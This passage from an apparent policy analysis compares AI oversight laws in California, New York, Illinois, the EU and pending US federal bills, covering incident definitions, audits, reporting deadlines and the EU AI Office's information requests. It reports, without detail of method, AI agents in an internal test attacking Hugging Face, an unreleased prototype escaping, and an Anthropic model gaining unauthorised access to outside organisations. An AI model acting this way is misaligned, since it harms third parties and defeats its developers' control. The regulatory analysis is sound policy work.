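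Newsom had already signed two bills that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether models comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The governor's office describes mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal, so the two laws apparently make qualified checkers available without requiring developers to hire them.

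Independence standards could make evaluators less reliant on companies' goodwill. But even a state-registered auditor has a reason to be lenient if it depends on one large client. California could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors to companies or by limiting how long a company may keep the same auditor.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that both, like California's SB 53, centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported in each.

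New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that meet the law's definition.

Illinois differs more. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An auditor who reads internal records could find a loss of control that injured nobody. The audit would partly make up for the narrow definition if the auditor looks for such events and the state learns of the findings.

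### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission says companies must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models. During that year, the Commission's AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about their methods.

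Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 guide to complying with the AI Act. Under the Code, a developer normally gives the AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models by the time the model goes on sale in Europe. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, describes its tests and safeguards, and includes any available reports by outside evaluators.

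The model report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more, and it often should. If a model behaves dangerously in one test run out of ten, five random examples will miss the problem 59 per cent of the time, while fifty will miss it only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm, such as damage to property. It must then update the report until the incident is over and send a final version within 60 days after the incident ends.

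A cybersecurity breach counts as a reportable incident under the EU AI Act even if nobody is injured, which is the main difference from the American definition. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier article reporting that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. OpenAI's home state concluded that its own law did not require a notice.

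Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to ask for what a company has not offered. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists the three main powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. An evaluation can include access to source code, and the Commission can have independent experts carry it out, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

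The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined €900 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

Article 78 of the AI Act addresses companies' fear of leaks by letting officials request only the data they strictly need and requiring them to protect trade secrets and source code. Article 78(5) allows officials to share confidential information with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena point out that the United States could use such an agreement to learn about its own developers from EU officials.

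### The first requests

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which covers testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security.

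Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's requests to leading developers were the first uses of its new powers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Virkkunen did not name the developers. In October she told a conference in Dublin that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

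Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the two companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Euronews linked the requests to the Hugging Face hack and to an Anthropic model gaining unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had already found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether Euronews was describing the August letters or a second set.

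If that account is right, the AI Office sensibly took what the companies offered before using its legal power to demand the rest. A testing institute without that power would have received only the documents the companies offered.

Some reports call the requests an investigation, which goes further than Virkkunen did in those statements. The Commission had apparently announced no fine or corrective measure by early December. The companies' answers are confidential, so the public may not learn whether they were complete unless the Commission takes further action.

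Staffing will limit how much the AI Office can do with the answers. Before enforcement began, the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission has since been hiring (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). But METR's investigators needed an AI model to read the transcripts from a single incident, so a team of 40 that requested records on that scale from several developers would need similar tools. It should avoid relying on a model made by the company it is checking.

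The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee can use it to tell officials which document to request. No one gave the EPA such a tip in 1997, when DuPont left the 1981 data on babies out of its answer to the agency.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal tests

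Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. The Act's text supports both sides. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and most ran on an unreleased prototype.

One argument for applying the Act is that Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI had also already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. A weaker argument is that the exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. It is weaker because OpenAI never meant to test them outside its own systems.

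The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute by asking about practices that protect both released and unreleased models, such as security and monitoring. It would have more trouble if it demanded the transcripts of the July test or tried to fine OpenAI for how it ran the test.

SB 53 covers unreleased models, but for most incidents only after somebody has been hurt. The AI Act covers incidents that hurt nobody, but perhaps only if the model is on the market. If an unreleased model escapes and injures nobody, as most of OpenAI's agents did in July, the incident may fall outside both laws.

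### Summaries and underlying data

California receives summaries under SB 53. Under the AI Act, the European Commission receives longer reports with a few samples of the underlying data, and it has the power to demand the rest.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| When a model is released | Public summaries of risk assessments | A confidential report with sample inputs and outputs |
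| While a model is used only internally | Confidential summaries, usually every three months | Disputed |
| After an incident | A date and a short description, if the incident qualifies | A first report within days, then updates and a final report |
| On demand | Nothing under SB 53 itself | Documents, access to the model and source code |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

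California can still obtain underlying data by other means. Its attorney general used a subpoena to investigate OpenAI, but by then the harm had already occurred and the state was preparing a lawsuit. SB 53 does not let the emergency office require answers to follow-up questions about a quarterly summary. Singer and colleagues accept that the law leaves companies to design their own precautions, but they want government bodies to verify what the companies claim. They also conclude that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

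The Commission's power to demand data will help only if its staff can tell when a summary hides something. Martino Lena argues that the Code specifies where a company must disclose information but largely lets it decide what is relevant. For example, when OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, a cautious choice because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. *ABC-Bench*, the biology test, instead leaves out questions that a model refused.

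Suppose that a model faces 100 dangerous questions, refuses 20 and answers 60 of the others correctly.

| How the tester treats refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 80% |
| Leaves them out | 75% |
| As failures | 60% |

Three companies with identical models could therefore report three different scores, and a regulator might require a safeguard from only one of them. Martino Lena suggests that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise, so that each developer would have to explain what it decided. This would reveal the choices with little effort. But to convert one company's score into another's, the AI Office would need the number of refusals as well as these explanations, and the transcripts to check that number.

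### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator could then refuse approval until the company handed over missing data, which is the FDA's main advantage. Approval at release would offer less protection against a prototype that escapes during an internal test.

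The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would deal with prototypes more directly by placing government evaluators inside the companies. If evaluators had been at OpenAI in May, they might have heard about the agents' messages from the team that noticed them, without waiting for a formal report. Hungary has proposed a similar arrangement for the EU, according to Martino Lena. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue and demand the developer's internal records through the court.

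Government evaluators inside a company could gradually adopt its staff's views, and they would see enough trade secrets that a leak would be very damaging. The draft would therefore need strict rules on confidentiality and on how long an evaluator stays at one company. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the second half of 2028. The draft has one Republican backer so far, and President Trump, who would have to sign it, has preferred the voluntary accord.
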